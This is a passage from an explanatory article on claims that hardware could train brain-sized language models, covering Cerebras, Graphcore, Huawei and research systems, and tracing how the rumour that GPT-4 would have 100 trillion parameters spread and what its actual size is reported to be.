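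Rajbhandari and colleagues therefore designed the first working version of their software for models of around 100 billion parameters, the size they thought existing machines could train in a reasonable time. In May 2020, the same month they described Turing-NLG as still the world's largest language model, OpenAI published GPT-3, which set the next record with 175 billion parameters. The 100-billion estimate was within a factor of two of GPT-3's size, though it concerned what was practical at the time rather than years ahead.

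Microsoft and Nvidia wrote in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) that clusters such as Selene had enough computing power for models with trillions of parameters. This was a claim about what the hardware could do, not a forecast that such models would be built.

In June 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, Hinton joked on Twitter that extrapolating its performance suggested that the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters. That number is 2⁴², and 42 is the answer in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Hinton gave no date and was not predicting what anyone would build. At Huang's growth rate, a model of that size would have appeared in spring 2021, around the time of the keynote.

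In mid-2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the hardware needed for larger models from Nvidia's result that 3,072 processors could train a dense model with a trillion parameters. At that ratio, a model with 10 trillion would need about 30,000 processors, more than the 27,648 in Summit, then the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer. They concluded that training a dense language model with more than 10 trillion parameters, a tenth of Huang's figure, would probably require building a larger supercomputer, linking several together, or keeping part of the model in memory outside the processors.

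## Claims that hardware could hold a brain-sized model

In August 2021, the chip maker Cerebras announced that one of its CS-2 computers, which were the size of a dorm-room refrigerator, could support a model with 120 trillion parameters. "Support" meant only that the machine had somewhere to store that many parameters and a way of getting them to the chip. Cerebras called the technology "brain-scale" because it put the brain at around 100 trillion synapses, and in the headline of its press release it promised "training of 120 trillion parameters on single CS-2". At the time, even a dense model with one trillion parameters would have taken months to train on thousands of processors.

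### How weight streaming works

Most manufacturers cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip with 850,000 cores. Even this chip has only 40 gigabytes of memory, according to *Multi-Million Core, Multi-Wafer AI Cluster* (Lie, 2021), a slide presentation by the company's chief hardware architect at the Hot Chips conference. That is enough for 20 billion parameters at two bytes each, about a ninth as many as GPT-3 has.

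Cerebras therefore kept the parameters in a separate memory unit, MemoryX, and sent them to the chip one layer at a time. It called this weight streaming. As Lie (2021), in *Announcing the Cerebras Architecture for Extreme-Scale AI*, describes it, a training step runs as follows:

1. The chip takes in a batch of training data, and MemoryX sends it the parameters of the first layer.
2. The chip calculates the layer's results and keeps them, but does not store the parameters. MemoryX then sends the next layer.
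3. After the last layer, the chip compares the model's predictions with the correct answers.
4. The chip works back through the layers in reverse order, calculates how each parameter should change, and sends these corrections (called gradients) to MemoryX.
5. MemoryX updates the parameters, and the next step begins.

The chip had to hold only the intermediate results, so the size of the model depended on how much memory the customer attached. MemoryX came in sizes from 4 terabytes, for 200 billion parameters, to 2,400 terabytes, for 120 trillion. But Lie said the chip limited the width of each layer to about 100,000. If the parameter count is estimated as 12 × layers × width², a dense transformer of that width would need about 1,000 layers to reach 120 trillion parameters, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

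A second product, SwarmX, connected up to 192 CS-2s. It sent every machine the same parameters but different training data, and added up the machines' gradients on the way back to MemoryX. Extra machines sped up training but did not increase the size of model the system could store.

### Cerebras's tests

In Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, Andrew Feldman, the head of Cerebras, said that the company had built the system "with synthetic parameters" and had not trained a model. He added that no model with 120 trillion parameters existed yet. Synthetic parameters are made-up numbers that stand in for trained ones. A test with them can show that the memory holds that many values and that the system can move them to the chip and back, but not whether a model of that size would learn anything useful or how long training would take.

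Lie presented measurements only for single layers. He showed how fully the chip used its cores on layers up to 65,536 wide, and how much time it saved on a layer the size of GPT-3's by skipping parameters equal to zero. For the cluster of 192 machines, he had only a projection based on Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws. Trader (2021) reported in *Wafer Scale to 'Brain-Scale'* that Feldman thought clusters of 16 and 32 machines were a realistic near-term goal. At the time, Cerebras had layers of GPT-3 running on the CS-2.

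Lie ended his talk by asking the audience to imagine training GPT-3 in a day. A dense model with 120 trillion parameters has 686 times as many, so training it on the same hardware and the same 300 billion tokens would take almost two years. Lie did not specify the number of machines. If training GPT-3 in a day took all 192, the single CS-2 in the headline would need about 360 years to train the larger model.

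Cerebras also seems to have mistaken Microsoft's claim that its software could handle a trillion-parameter model for evidence that Microsoft had trained one. Cerebras's chart of recent language models ended with "MSFT-1T", a Microsoft model with one trillion parameters, and Feldman told Trader that training it had taken 25,000 to 30,000 petaflop-days, or about 2.2 to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Four months earlier, *ZeRO-Infinity*, a paper by Microsoft engineers (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021), had named GPT-3 as the largest dense model anyone had trained, and said only that Microsoft's software could scale to over a trillion parameters on 800 processors.

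### Graphcore's Good computer

In March 2022 the British chip maker Graphcore announced a machine for models more than four times as large, with 500 trillion parameters. Toon and Knowles (2022), in *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, promised to deliver it by 2024. They named it the Good computer after Jack Good, who in 1965 had described a machine more intelligent than any person. The computer would have up to 4 petabytes of memory, perform over 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations per second) and cost about $120 million.

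Graphcore did not yet have the chips for the Good computer. AIwire's *Graphcore Announces Wafer-on-Wafer IPU, ‘Good’ Computer* reported that the machine would use 8,192 processors of a future generation. The Decoder's *Graphcore unveils new AI chip and "ultra-intelligence computer"* reported that the largest system Graphcore then offered reached 350 petaflops, so the Good computer would have to be almost 30 times as fast. It would have eight times as many processors, and each would have to be about 3.5 times as fast as the current one.

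Graphcore co-founder Simon Knowles told AIwire that the company did not know exactly what it would take to surpass the brain. He reasoned that AI was still two or three orders of magnitude short, since the largest models had about a trillion parameters and the brain had hundreds of trillions of synaptic weights.

Graphcore never announced that it had delivered a Good computer. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank bought the company in July 2024, the year the machine was due.

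### The memory needed for training

The published specification leaves a gap between storing a model and training it, because training takes up much more memory than the parameters alone. Most developers of large language models use a method called Adam to adjust the parameters. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to decide how far to move it. Engineers also do most of the arithmetic with two-byte numbers to save time, but keep more precise four-byte copies so that small adjustments do not get lost in rounding. Rajbhandari and colleagues add this up to 20 bytes per parameter:

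| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter | 2 |
| Its gradient | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the parameter | 4 |
| A more precise copy of the gradient | 4 |
| The running average of the gradients | 4 |
| The running average of their squares | 4 |
| Total | 20 |

Software that does without the precise copy of the gradient needs 16 bytes.

Cerebras had allowed for all of this, since its 2.4 petabytes come to exactly 20 bytes for each of 120 trillion parameters, and Lie said the capacity included the optimiser's data. Graphcore's 4 petabytes come to only 8 bytes for each of 500 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size at 16 to 20 bytes per parameter would take 8 to 10 petabytes, at least twice what Graphcore announced. Four petabytes would have been enough to train a model with 200 to 250 trillion parameters in the standard way, still more than the 100 trillion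 that Graphcore gave as the minimum for the brain.

Graphcore may have meant only that the computer could run such models, not train them. Knowles said the memory would allow models of many hundreds of trillions of parameters to be "hosted", and a computer that only runs a finished model does not need to store the gradients and averages. At two bytes each, 500 trillion parameters take up one petabyte, which would have fit easily in the Good computer's memory. Somebody would still have had to train the model first, and Graphcore did not explain how.

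### The time needed for training

Computing speed was a harder limit than memory. A dense model with 500 trillion parameters, trained on only the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3, requires:

6 × 500 trillion × 300 billion = 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

9 × 10²⁶ FLOP / 10¹⁹ FLOP per second = 9 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.9 years

This assumes that all 8,192 processors run constantly at full speed. Narayanan and colleagues had achieved about half the theoretical maximum on Nvidia's processors, and at half speed the Good computer would have taken 5.7 years. If the developer had increased the number of training tokens in proportion to the parameters, training would have taken about 8,000 years even at full speed.

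A mixture-of-experts model that used one percent of its 500 trillion parameters on each token would need as much memory as a dense model of the same size, but the Good computer, running at full speed, could train it on 300 billion tokens in about ten days. Toon and Knowles did not say whether they meant dense or sparse models, but the machine could have trained only a sparse model of that size in a reasonable time.

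### Research demonstrations

Between April 2021 and April 2022, four research teams testing the same limits on real machines reported systems for models with 10 trillion parameters or more.

| System | Team | Largest model | Type | Machine | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-Infinity | Microsoft | 32 trillion | dense language model | 512 Nvidia V100 processors | tested size and speed |
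| M6-10T | Alibaba | 10 trillion | MoE model for text and images | 512 Nvidia V100 processors | trained for about 10 days |
| Persia | Kuaishou and ETH Zürich | 100 trillion | recommender | rented machines on Google's cloud | tested capacity |
| BaGuaLu | Chinese researchers | 174 trillion | MoE model | a new Sunway supercomputer | trained 1.93 trillion, showed that 174 trillion was possible |

ZeRO-Infinity is software that works much like weight streaming but runs on ordinary servers. It keeps the parameters, gradients and averages in the servers' main memory and on solid-state drives, and fetches those for the next layers while the processors are still working on the current one. Each server reads a different piece of a layer at the same time, so no single connection slows down the loading.

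The 512 processors had about 16 terabytes of their own memory. A model with 32 trillion parameters needs 640 terabytes at 20 bytes per parameter, and the drives in the 32 servers could hold 896 terabytes. Rajbhandari and colleagues also listed figures for a model with 101 trillion parameters, which would need 1,846 terabytes, and for a cluster of 96 such servers, whose drives could hold 2,688 terabytes. By these figures, an existing type of Nvidia cluster could store a brain-sized model four months before Cerebras announced its machine.

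The team reported speeds for models of up to 20 trillion parameters. At that size, each processor performed 34 trillion operations per second, so training on 300 billion tokens would take the 512 processors about 65 years. Rajbhandari and colleagues concluded that memory no longer limited the size of models, but that training tens or hundreds of trillions of parameters in a reasonable time would still take "massive leaps in compute". Their paper is more informative than either vendor's announcement because it reports both how large a model the hardware could hold and what still prevented training at that scale.

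*M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a trained model with 10 trillion parameters, though the model was much smaller for most of the run. The finished model had 48 layers with 10,240 experts in each. During the first stage of training, all 48 layers shared one set of parameters, so the model had only about 210 billion distinct parameters. The team then gave each layer its own copy of the shared set and let training adjust each copy separately.

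The team used shared parameters for part of the run because a full-size training step took about 180 seconds, most of it spent moving parameters between main memory and the processors, while a step with shared parameters took 14 seconds. The whole run took about ten days and had 15,000 steps. From those figures, roughly 11,000 steps must have used the shared parameters and 4,000 the full 10 trillion. The team also trained the full-size model from scratch for about three days and completed only 1,300 steps.

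After training on the same number of examples, M6-10T predicted its training material better than Alibaba's earlier one-trillion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues left open whether it would also do better on practical tasks, and their smaller experiments give some reason to doubt it. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained by the same two-stage method, scored 16.52 on a test of predicting Wikipedia text, where lower is better. Their ordinary model with 350 million parameters, a quarter as many, scored almost the same, 16.59, and wrote better summaries. Longer training might have helped the larger model.

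The M6-10T run also qualifies the calculation about Graphcore's memory. Alibaba's servers had about 750 gigabytes of main memory for every eight processors. Including the processors' own memory, the run had at most 64 terabytes, or 6.4 bytes for each of the 10 trillion parameters, so Lin and colleagues must have used a method that stores less than standard Adam. At 6.4 bytes each, 500 trillion parameters would take 3.2 petabytes, which would fit in the Good computer.

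Persia, a system for training recommenders, reached 100 trillion parameters in November 2021, but almost all of them were entries in a lookup table. Recommenders estimate whether a person will click on a video or an advertisement. The table holds a short row of numbers for every user, every video and many combinations of the two. For each prediction, the recommender looks up the few rows it needs and passes them to a neural network, which does nearly all the arithmetic. Lian, Yuan and colleagues (2021) write in *Persia* that the table can make up more than 99.99 percent of such a model. In a model with 100 trillion parameters, that leaves fewer than 10 billion for the network.

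Making the table larger adds almost no computation, because each prediction still uses only a few rows. A recommender can therefore have hundreds of times as many parameters as GPT-3 and still need far less arithmetic per prediction than GPT-3 needs per token. Storing the table is harder, because 100 trillion parameters at two bytes each fill 200 terabytes, which Lian and colleagues expected to spread over hundreds of machines.

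Their main contribution was a way to cut the time those machines spend waiting. Training is slow if all the machines wait for one another after each step, but if none of them wait, they adjust the network from outdated values and its accuracy suffers. Persia lets the machines update the table without waiting, because two of them rarely change the same row at the same time, and makes them wait only when they update the network. In tests, Persia was up to 7.12 times as fast as rival systems. Lian and colleagues called the 100-trillion-parameter run a capacity test and published the setup so that others could repeat it.

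They also wrote that the era of 100 trillion parameters was "just around the corner". They based this forecast on the growth of recommenders from one billion parameters at Google in 2016 to 12 trillion at Facebook in 2021. Recommenders only had to grow about eightfold more to reach 100 trillion, so this was a much safer prediction than Huang's for language models, but we can infer little from it about how capable AI would become.

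The Decoder reported that in 2022 a Chinese team used a Sunway supercomputer to train a model with 1.93 trillion parameters, slightly larger than the Switch Transformer, and showed that its software, BaGuaLu, made models with 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion parameters possible. The South China Morning Post reported that the team had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, rivalling the number of synapses in the brain. That is about 90 times the size The Decoder gave for the trained model.

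These projects show that engineers had largely solved the storage problem by 2022, but none of them produced a language model with 100 trillion parameters that anyone could use. To produce one, a developer would have had to train it for long enough on enough data, then check that it was better than a smaller model trained for the same cost.

### The vendors' defence

Feldman told Wired that Cerebras had not trained a large model because "we're infrastructure builders". Customers cannot train a model until they have a machine that can store it, and designing a chip takes years, so a manufacturer has to plan for models larger than today's. Feldman also had OpenAI in mind as a customer, having heard from the company that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters.

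Some outside experts shared his expectations. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, an early Cerebras customer, said in Cerebras's press release that language models had improved in step with their parameter counts and that researchers could now explore brain-sized ones. The analyst Karl Freund told Trader that models were doubling in size every 3.5 months. At that rate, the largest would have grown from one trillion parameters to 120 trillion in two years, so a machine designed for that size would soon have been needed.

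Mike Demler, an analyst at the Linley Group, told Wired that the product made sense only for training the very largest models and that it was unclear how many customers would want it, since some were designing their own chips. He could not judge the product's speed, efficiency or cost because Cerebras had not published any benchmarks. His colleague Linley Gwennap thought that even a handful of customers buying 16 to 32 machines would greatly increase Cerebras's revenue, but he also said that the main obstacle to using huge models was the time it took to train them.

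The defence is reasonable for the hardware, because MemoryX came in many sizes and a customer with a model of 200 billion parameters did not have to pay for 120 trillion. It is less convincing for the publicity. In the press release, Feldman said that Cerebras had increased the size of the largest networks possible "by 100 times". The number of parameters the system could store had increased a hundredfold, but Cerebras's own projections implied that training a model of that size would take years. Later events also could not disprove the 120 trillion figure, because the system would have that capacity whether or not anyone used it.

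### Later claims from Cerebras and Huawei

When Cerebras launched the CS-3, the CS-2's successor, in March 2024, it gave the maximum model size as 24 trillion parameters, a fifth of its earlier figure. According to Live Science, reported training on the CS-3 and on Nvidia's competing GB200 NVL72 system involved models of around a trillion parameters, far below that limit.

In September 2025 Huawei announced a cluster of 524,288 of its Ascend 950DT processors for models with up to tens of trillions of parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025). A year later it presented Peerium, the architecture behind that cluster, and put the limit at 40 trillion parameters. By then it was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 processor cards, or about half the processors first planned, if each card carries one.

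The same calculations give very different results for this machine than for the Good computer. At 20 bytes each, 40 trillion parameters need 800 terabytes. Huawei builds its clusters from SuperPoDs, which are units of 8,192 processors. If the model were divided among the processors of a single SuperPoD, it would take up about 98 gigabytes on each.

Training time is no longer prohibitive either. Huawei's published figures imply that each processor peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second with one-byte numbers, and the whole cluster at 2.56 × 10²⁰. Training a dense model with 40 trillion parameters on 300 billion tokens would need 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the cluster a little over three days at peak speed. If the number of tokens grew in proportion to the parameters, training would take about two years. Real training runs slower than the peak, but a sparse model would need only a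 fraction of the arithmetic. If the cluster works as planned, Huawei's claim of 40 trillion parameters is much more realistic than Graphcore's claim of 500 trillion was.

Huawei's Liao Heng also gave more detail with his forecast than the vendors of 2021 had. In a press release, Huawei (2026) quotes him as saying that the models developers train today are "already in the 5T parameter range", though he did not name any. He expected Chinese laboratories to aim for 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, which would be two to eight times that size. In 2021, by contrast, Cerebras offered capacity for models 120 times as large as those it considered the biggest of the day.

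The forecast runs until September 2028. Liao has a stake in it, since he said training such models would require a cluster of the size Huawei was building. Supply may be the main constraint. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that large-scale deliveries of the SuperPoDs for training would not start until the end of 2026 or early 2027, and that Huawei could not make enough to meet demand even within China.

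## The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters

In an August 2021 interview about Cerebras's machine for brain-sized models, Andrew Feldman told Wired, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters" (*A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*). He expected it to take "several years". OpenAI had not published a size or a date.

Over the next year and a half, other people repeated this remark as fact and said the model was due within months, although OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, denied the claim twice. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. OpenAI did not disclose its size, but press and analyst reports put it at 1 to 1.8 trillion parameters.

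Feldman was relaying a private conversation, and he was selling a machine for models with 120 trillion parameters. Wired also quoted Altman, who had invested in Cerebras. Asked whether a GPT model 100 times larger would be smarter, Altman said it was hard to be sure but that he was "optimistic". Wired printed no comment from him on Feldman's figure.

### A hypothetical model from 2020

People had connected the name GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters a year before the interview. The podcast host Lex Fridman (2020), in the short video *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*, asked what it would cost to train a language model with one parameter for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. He called this imaginary model GPT-4HB. He started from an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 and assumed that the cost would rise in proportion to the number of parameters:

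$4.6 million × 100 trillion / 175 billion ≈ $2.6 billion

Fridman then cited an OpenAI paper which found that training efficiency had been doubling every 16 months. He projected from that trend that the model would cost $325 million in 2024, $40 million in 2028 and $5 million in 2032, according to the transcript of *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*. The paper does not support that projection. It measured how much less computation researchers needed to match an older network's performance, a saving they can make by designing a better network. But training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters on a fixed amount of text takes about the same number of operations in any year, so its cost falls only as computation gets cheaper.

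Fridman made no claim about OpenAI's plans. Within a week, however, a post on an AI forum, *Towards GPT-4* (infurl, 2020), described the video as a cost estimate for "a hypothetical GPT-4 model". The post said the model would be ten times the size of GPT-3, but Fridman's figure was about 570 times.

### How "about" and "several years" disappeared

On 11 September 2021, a few weeks after Feldman's interview, the AI writer Alberto Romero published an article headlined *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters — 500x the Size of GPT-3*. He later described his part in the rumour in *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, an essay written between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It is the fullest account of how the claim spread, but it is one participant's recollection, and the view counts are his own figures.

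Romero quoted Feldman word for word in the article but left "about" out of the headline. That word had indicated that OpenAI had not yet settled on a design. He also wrote that GPT-4 would come out in "a few years", a little sooner than Feldman's "several". He could not check the claim and accepted it because it looked like a scoop. He later thought Feldman might have meant a model after GPT-4.

On OpenAI's user forum, daveshapautomator labelled the claim a rumour in *Rumor: GPT-4 to be 500x larger, available in a few years*, but added that if it was true, people could expect superhuman AI within a few years. Other members soon replied that Altman had contradicted the rumour. One could not find the link to his remarks, and another posted a link but noted that the site seemed to be having problems.

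The denial was hard to find because Altman had not meant it for publication. He made it in September 2021 at an online meetup of about 250 people, most of them from LessWrong, a forum where the risks of AI are a major topic. One attendee posted a summary there but removed it at Altman's request, and no recording exists. The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future* reported the main points. Altman said that a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and OpenAI was not aiming for one with GPT-4. He expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than GPT-3 but to use much more computing power, with most of the improvement coming from better data, algorithms and fine-tuning.

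Anyone who wanted to correct the rumour therefore had to cite a second-hand summary of a private talk. Feldman's report of his conversation with OpenAI was also second-hand, but Altman was in a far better position to know. His remarks described plans at the time, some of which changed. For instance, he said that GPT-4 would handle only text, but the finished model also accepted images.

Romero knew of the denial but stayed silent for seven months because Altman had asked participants to be discreet. In April 2022 he published a correction, *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here's What We Know About It*, which said that GPT-4 would not have 100 trillion parameters "as I hypothesized in a previous article", although the earlier headline had stated the figure as fact. He also added a notice to the original article, and in November 2022 he published a third piece that rejected the figure again. On 1 November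 2022 a personal blog reposted the original headline and opening paragraphs without any correction.

### The pictures of two circles

The claim spread furthest as a picture, with a small circle for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and an enormous one for GPT-4's supposed 100 trillion. Romero had seen such pictures before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but they became far more popular afterwards, when millions of people became interested in the company's next model. Some versions used GPT-3 as a stand-in for ChatGPT. The people who posted the pictures rarely gave a source or expressed doubt.

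By Romero's count, two of these pictures drew 5 million views on Twitter, not including similar posts on LinkedIn and Reddit. His original article had drawn about 100,000 views and his April 2022 correction about 200,000, so the pictures had about 25 times as many views as the correction. He had expected people to trace the figure back to his article and find the notice there, but few did.

By this stage, people repeating the rumour had dropped both of Feldman's qualifications, that the figure was rough and that the model was several years away. On a forum run by DeepLearning.AI, a company that teaches courses on AI, Juan_Olano shared one of the pictures from LinkedIn. He wrote that GPT-4 was expected within the next few months and that the numbers in the picture were the two models' exact parameter counts.

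Fridman has given a different account of where the picture came from. Days after GPT-4's release, he interviewed Altman on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Sam Altman: OpenAI CEO on GPT-4, ChatGPT, and the Future of AI*. Altman knew the picture as "the big purple circle" but did not know who had made it. Fridman told him it came from his own presentation, given when GPT-3 was released, which compared the model with the brain. He said journalists had taken a snapshot out of context. Fridman regretted using the name GPT-4 and thought he should have said "GPT-N".

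The two accounts could both be true. The picture may have come from Fridman's presentation, while the belief that OpenAI was planning such a model may have come from Feldman's interview and Romero's article. Neither man identifies who first connected the picture with that belief.

In January 2023 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman about a picture she had seen on Twitter comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he called the rumour mill "a ridiculous thing" and said he did not know where it all came from. He said "people are begging to be disappointed and they will be", because they expected an artificial general intelligence and OpenAI did not have one. Futurism reported that he also called the 100-trillion claim "complete bullshit" in the interview. That phrase is not in the transcript, which its editor shortened and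 tidied. Fortune (2023) quoted his remark about disappointment the day after GPT-4 came out.

In the podcast that March, Altman argued that people had become caught up in parameter counts as they once had in processor clock speeds. He said few people know how many gigahertz their phone runs at, because they care about what it can do. He still did not say how many parameters GPT-4 had.

### Evidence on GPT-4's actual size

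OpenAI left the number of parameters out of the technical report it published with GPT-4. The betting site Polymarket had opened a market on that number about a month before the release. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a newsletter on prediction markets, described the market as off to a tough start because nobody could tell which bets had won.

The first detailed press report came ten days after GPT-4's release, in Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023). According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters*, Semafor cited eight anonymous sources and put the size at one trillion parameters. Semafor had correctly reported Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI and the use of GPT-4 in Bing before either was official. But its article was mainly about Musk's break with OpenAI, and its sources may not have known the model's design. The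 figure may also have been rounded.

Later in 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a more specific leak. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) says the leak described a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. The experts alone total 1.78 trillion, which is consistent with the overall figure. A description this detailed is more likely than a single round number to come from someone who knows the model, but SemiAnalysis's sources were also anonymous.

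The third piece of evidence came from Nvidia. In his keynote of March 2024, Jensen Huang showed a slide listing a model called "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia supplies OpenAI's processors and could well have known the size of its models. The slide did not name GPT-4, however, and Windows Report thought it might refer to a later model. Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia and a former OpenAI intern, did name GPT-4, posting that 2,000 of the company's new Blackwell processors could train "GPT-4-1.8T" in 90 days. By then the SemiAnalysis figure had been public for months, so Huang and Fan may simply have been repeating it. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the number.

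GPT-4 therefore probably has 1.8 trillion parameters, though this is unconfirmed. The rumoured 100 trillion is far too high in any case, since even ten times the leaked figure would be less than a fifth of it.

If the leak is accurate, Altman's statement that GPT-4 would be not much larger than GPT-3 would be wrong for total parameters but could be roughly right for active ones. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters has ten times as many as GPT-3. But if its router sends each token to one or two of the 16 experts, it uses only about 110 to 220 billion expert parameters per token, close to GPT-3's 175 billion.

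### Estimates before the release

Romero had no inside information when he corrected his article in April 2022 and replaced the 100 trillion figure with a guess of 175 to 280 billion parameters. He based this on Altman's remarks and on recent results in which smaller models trained on more data had beaten larger ones. He also expected GPT-4 to be a dense model, since OpenAI's earlier language models had all been dense. He thought training it would take 10 to 20 times GPT-3's compute.

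In February 2023 another forecaster estimated GPT-4's size from the hardware OpenAI might have used. He assumed that OpenAI had between 2,000 and 15,000 Nvidia A100 processors and ran them for one to six months. His central estimate was 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's compute. He took the model size that would make the best use of that much compute, about 200 billion parameters. After GPT-4's release he raised this to between 300 and 500 billion, still well below the figure leaked later.

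Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a larger model. In *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)*, 110 of them gave a median of 3.6 trillion parameters. The middle half of the forecast ran from 1.4 to 8.9 trillion, and they put only 2.4 percent of the probability above 50 trillion. The forecast is undated, but its wide range suggests that most of the forecasters made their estimates before the leaks.

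A second Metaculus question, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* (RyanBeck, 2022), opened on 29 December 2022 and stayed open for two years. The final median was 1.765 trillion, and the middle half of forecasts ranged only from 1.68 to 1.85 trillion. The 70 forecasters almost certainly agreed so closely because of the leak reported by SemiAnalysis, so their agreement should not count as a successful prediction. Metaculus resolved both questions as ambiguous because OpenAI had not published a figure.

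The table compares the reported 1.8 trillion parameters with the estimates made without knowledge of the leaks. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Estimate by | Date | Parameters | Error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman | August 2021 | about 100 trillion | 1.7 too high |
| Romero | April 2022 | 175 to 280 billion | 0.8 to 1.0 too low |
| A forecaster working from hardware | February 2023 | about 200 billion | 1.0 too low |
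| Metaculus | undated, probably before the leaks | 3.6 trillion | 0.3 too high |

If the leak is right, the two estimates based on careful reasoning about training were too low by a factor of six to ten. Both assumed a dense model, and they are much closer to GPT-4's leaked count of active parameters.

Metaculus forecasters also predicted compute well. In January 2022, Tamay (2022) asked *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*, and the final median forecast was 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Metaculus resolved the question in October 2023 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 67 times GPT-3's compute, so the median was too low by a factor of 1.6. However, forecasters could keep updating after GPT-4 came out, and the official answer was an outside estimate.

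The same community thought a 100-trillion-parameter model was more likely when the question was not limited to OpenAI. On a related question listed beside RyanBeck's, it gave a 24 percent chance that somebody would train a dense model of at least that size before 2026.

### What a reader could have checked in 2021

Brown and colleagues had published everything needed for a rough check in their 2020 paper on GPT-3. If OpenAI had trained a dense model with 100 trillion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens, it would have needed:

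6 × 100 trillion × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

1.8 × 10²⁶ / 3.14 × 10²³ ≈ 573 times GPT-3's training compute

OpenAI had used about 10,000 processors for GPT-3. At the speed Narayanan and colleagues had measured on Nvidia's A100 processors, 10,000 A100s would have needed three and a half years to finish the calculation. To finish in 90 days, OpenAI would have needed about 142,000.

Feldman's "several years" left time for faster chips and larger budgets, so the calculation is weaker evidence against his original remark than against later versions. By December 2022, people were sharing pictures of a model they expected within months, so OpenAI would already have had to do most of the training. The 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Metaculus later accepted for GPT-4 is less than an eighth of what a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would have required. Even with no more text than GPT-3 used, that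 much computation could have trained a dense model with only about 12 trillion parameters.

Running the model would have been expensive too. A reader of Juan_Olano's post asked how much space the parameters would take up at four bytes each, which comes to 400 terabytes. Two bytes are usually enough, and *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* calculates that one trillion parameters then fill 50 A100 processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each, which cost about $100 an hour to run. For 100 trillion parameters, that comes to 5,000 processors and $10,000 an hour just to keep one copy of the model ready for use.

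These checks do much less to rule out a mixture-of-experts model. If one percent of its parameters were active, training it on GPT-3's data would take less than six times GPT-3's compute, well within OpenAI's means. Holding it in memory would still take thousands of processors. Feldman did not say whether he meant this type of model or a dense one. The best evidence available in 2021 against a mixture-of-experts model of that size was Altman's denial, which The Decoder had already reported.

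## What was built between 2020 and 2026

By December 2026, three years after the deadline in Huang's forecast, the two largest language models with published parameter counts had 2.8 trillion parameters each, about 3 percent of the 100 trillion he expected. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one of them, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Microsoft announced in October that the other, MAI-Base-2, had finished pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Both are mixture-of-experts models and use less than 4 percent of their parameters on each token.

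### Published sizes

The table lists prominent language models from the Switch Transformer onwards. "Disclosed" means that the developer has made the count public.

| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | a small fraction | disclosed |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | all (dense) | disclosed |
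| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | perhaps 110–220 billion, in the experts alone | leaked, unconfirmed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | all (dense) | disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | disclosed |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | disclosed |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | – | disclosed |
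| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | by July 2026 | 1.6 trillion | – | disclosed |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | disclosed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | by August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | about 95 billion | disclosed |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | disclosed |
| MAI-Base-2 | Microsoft | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion | disclosed |
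| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | disclosed |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | disclosed |
| MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | disclosed |

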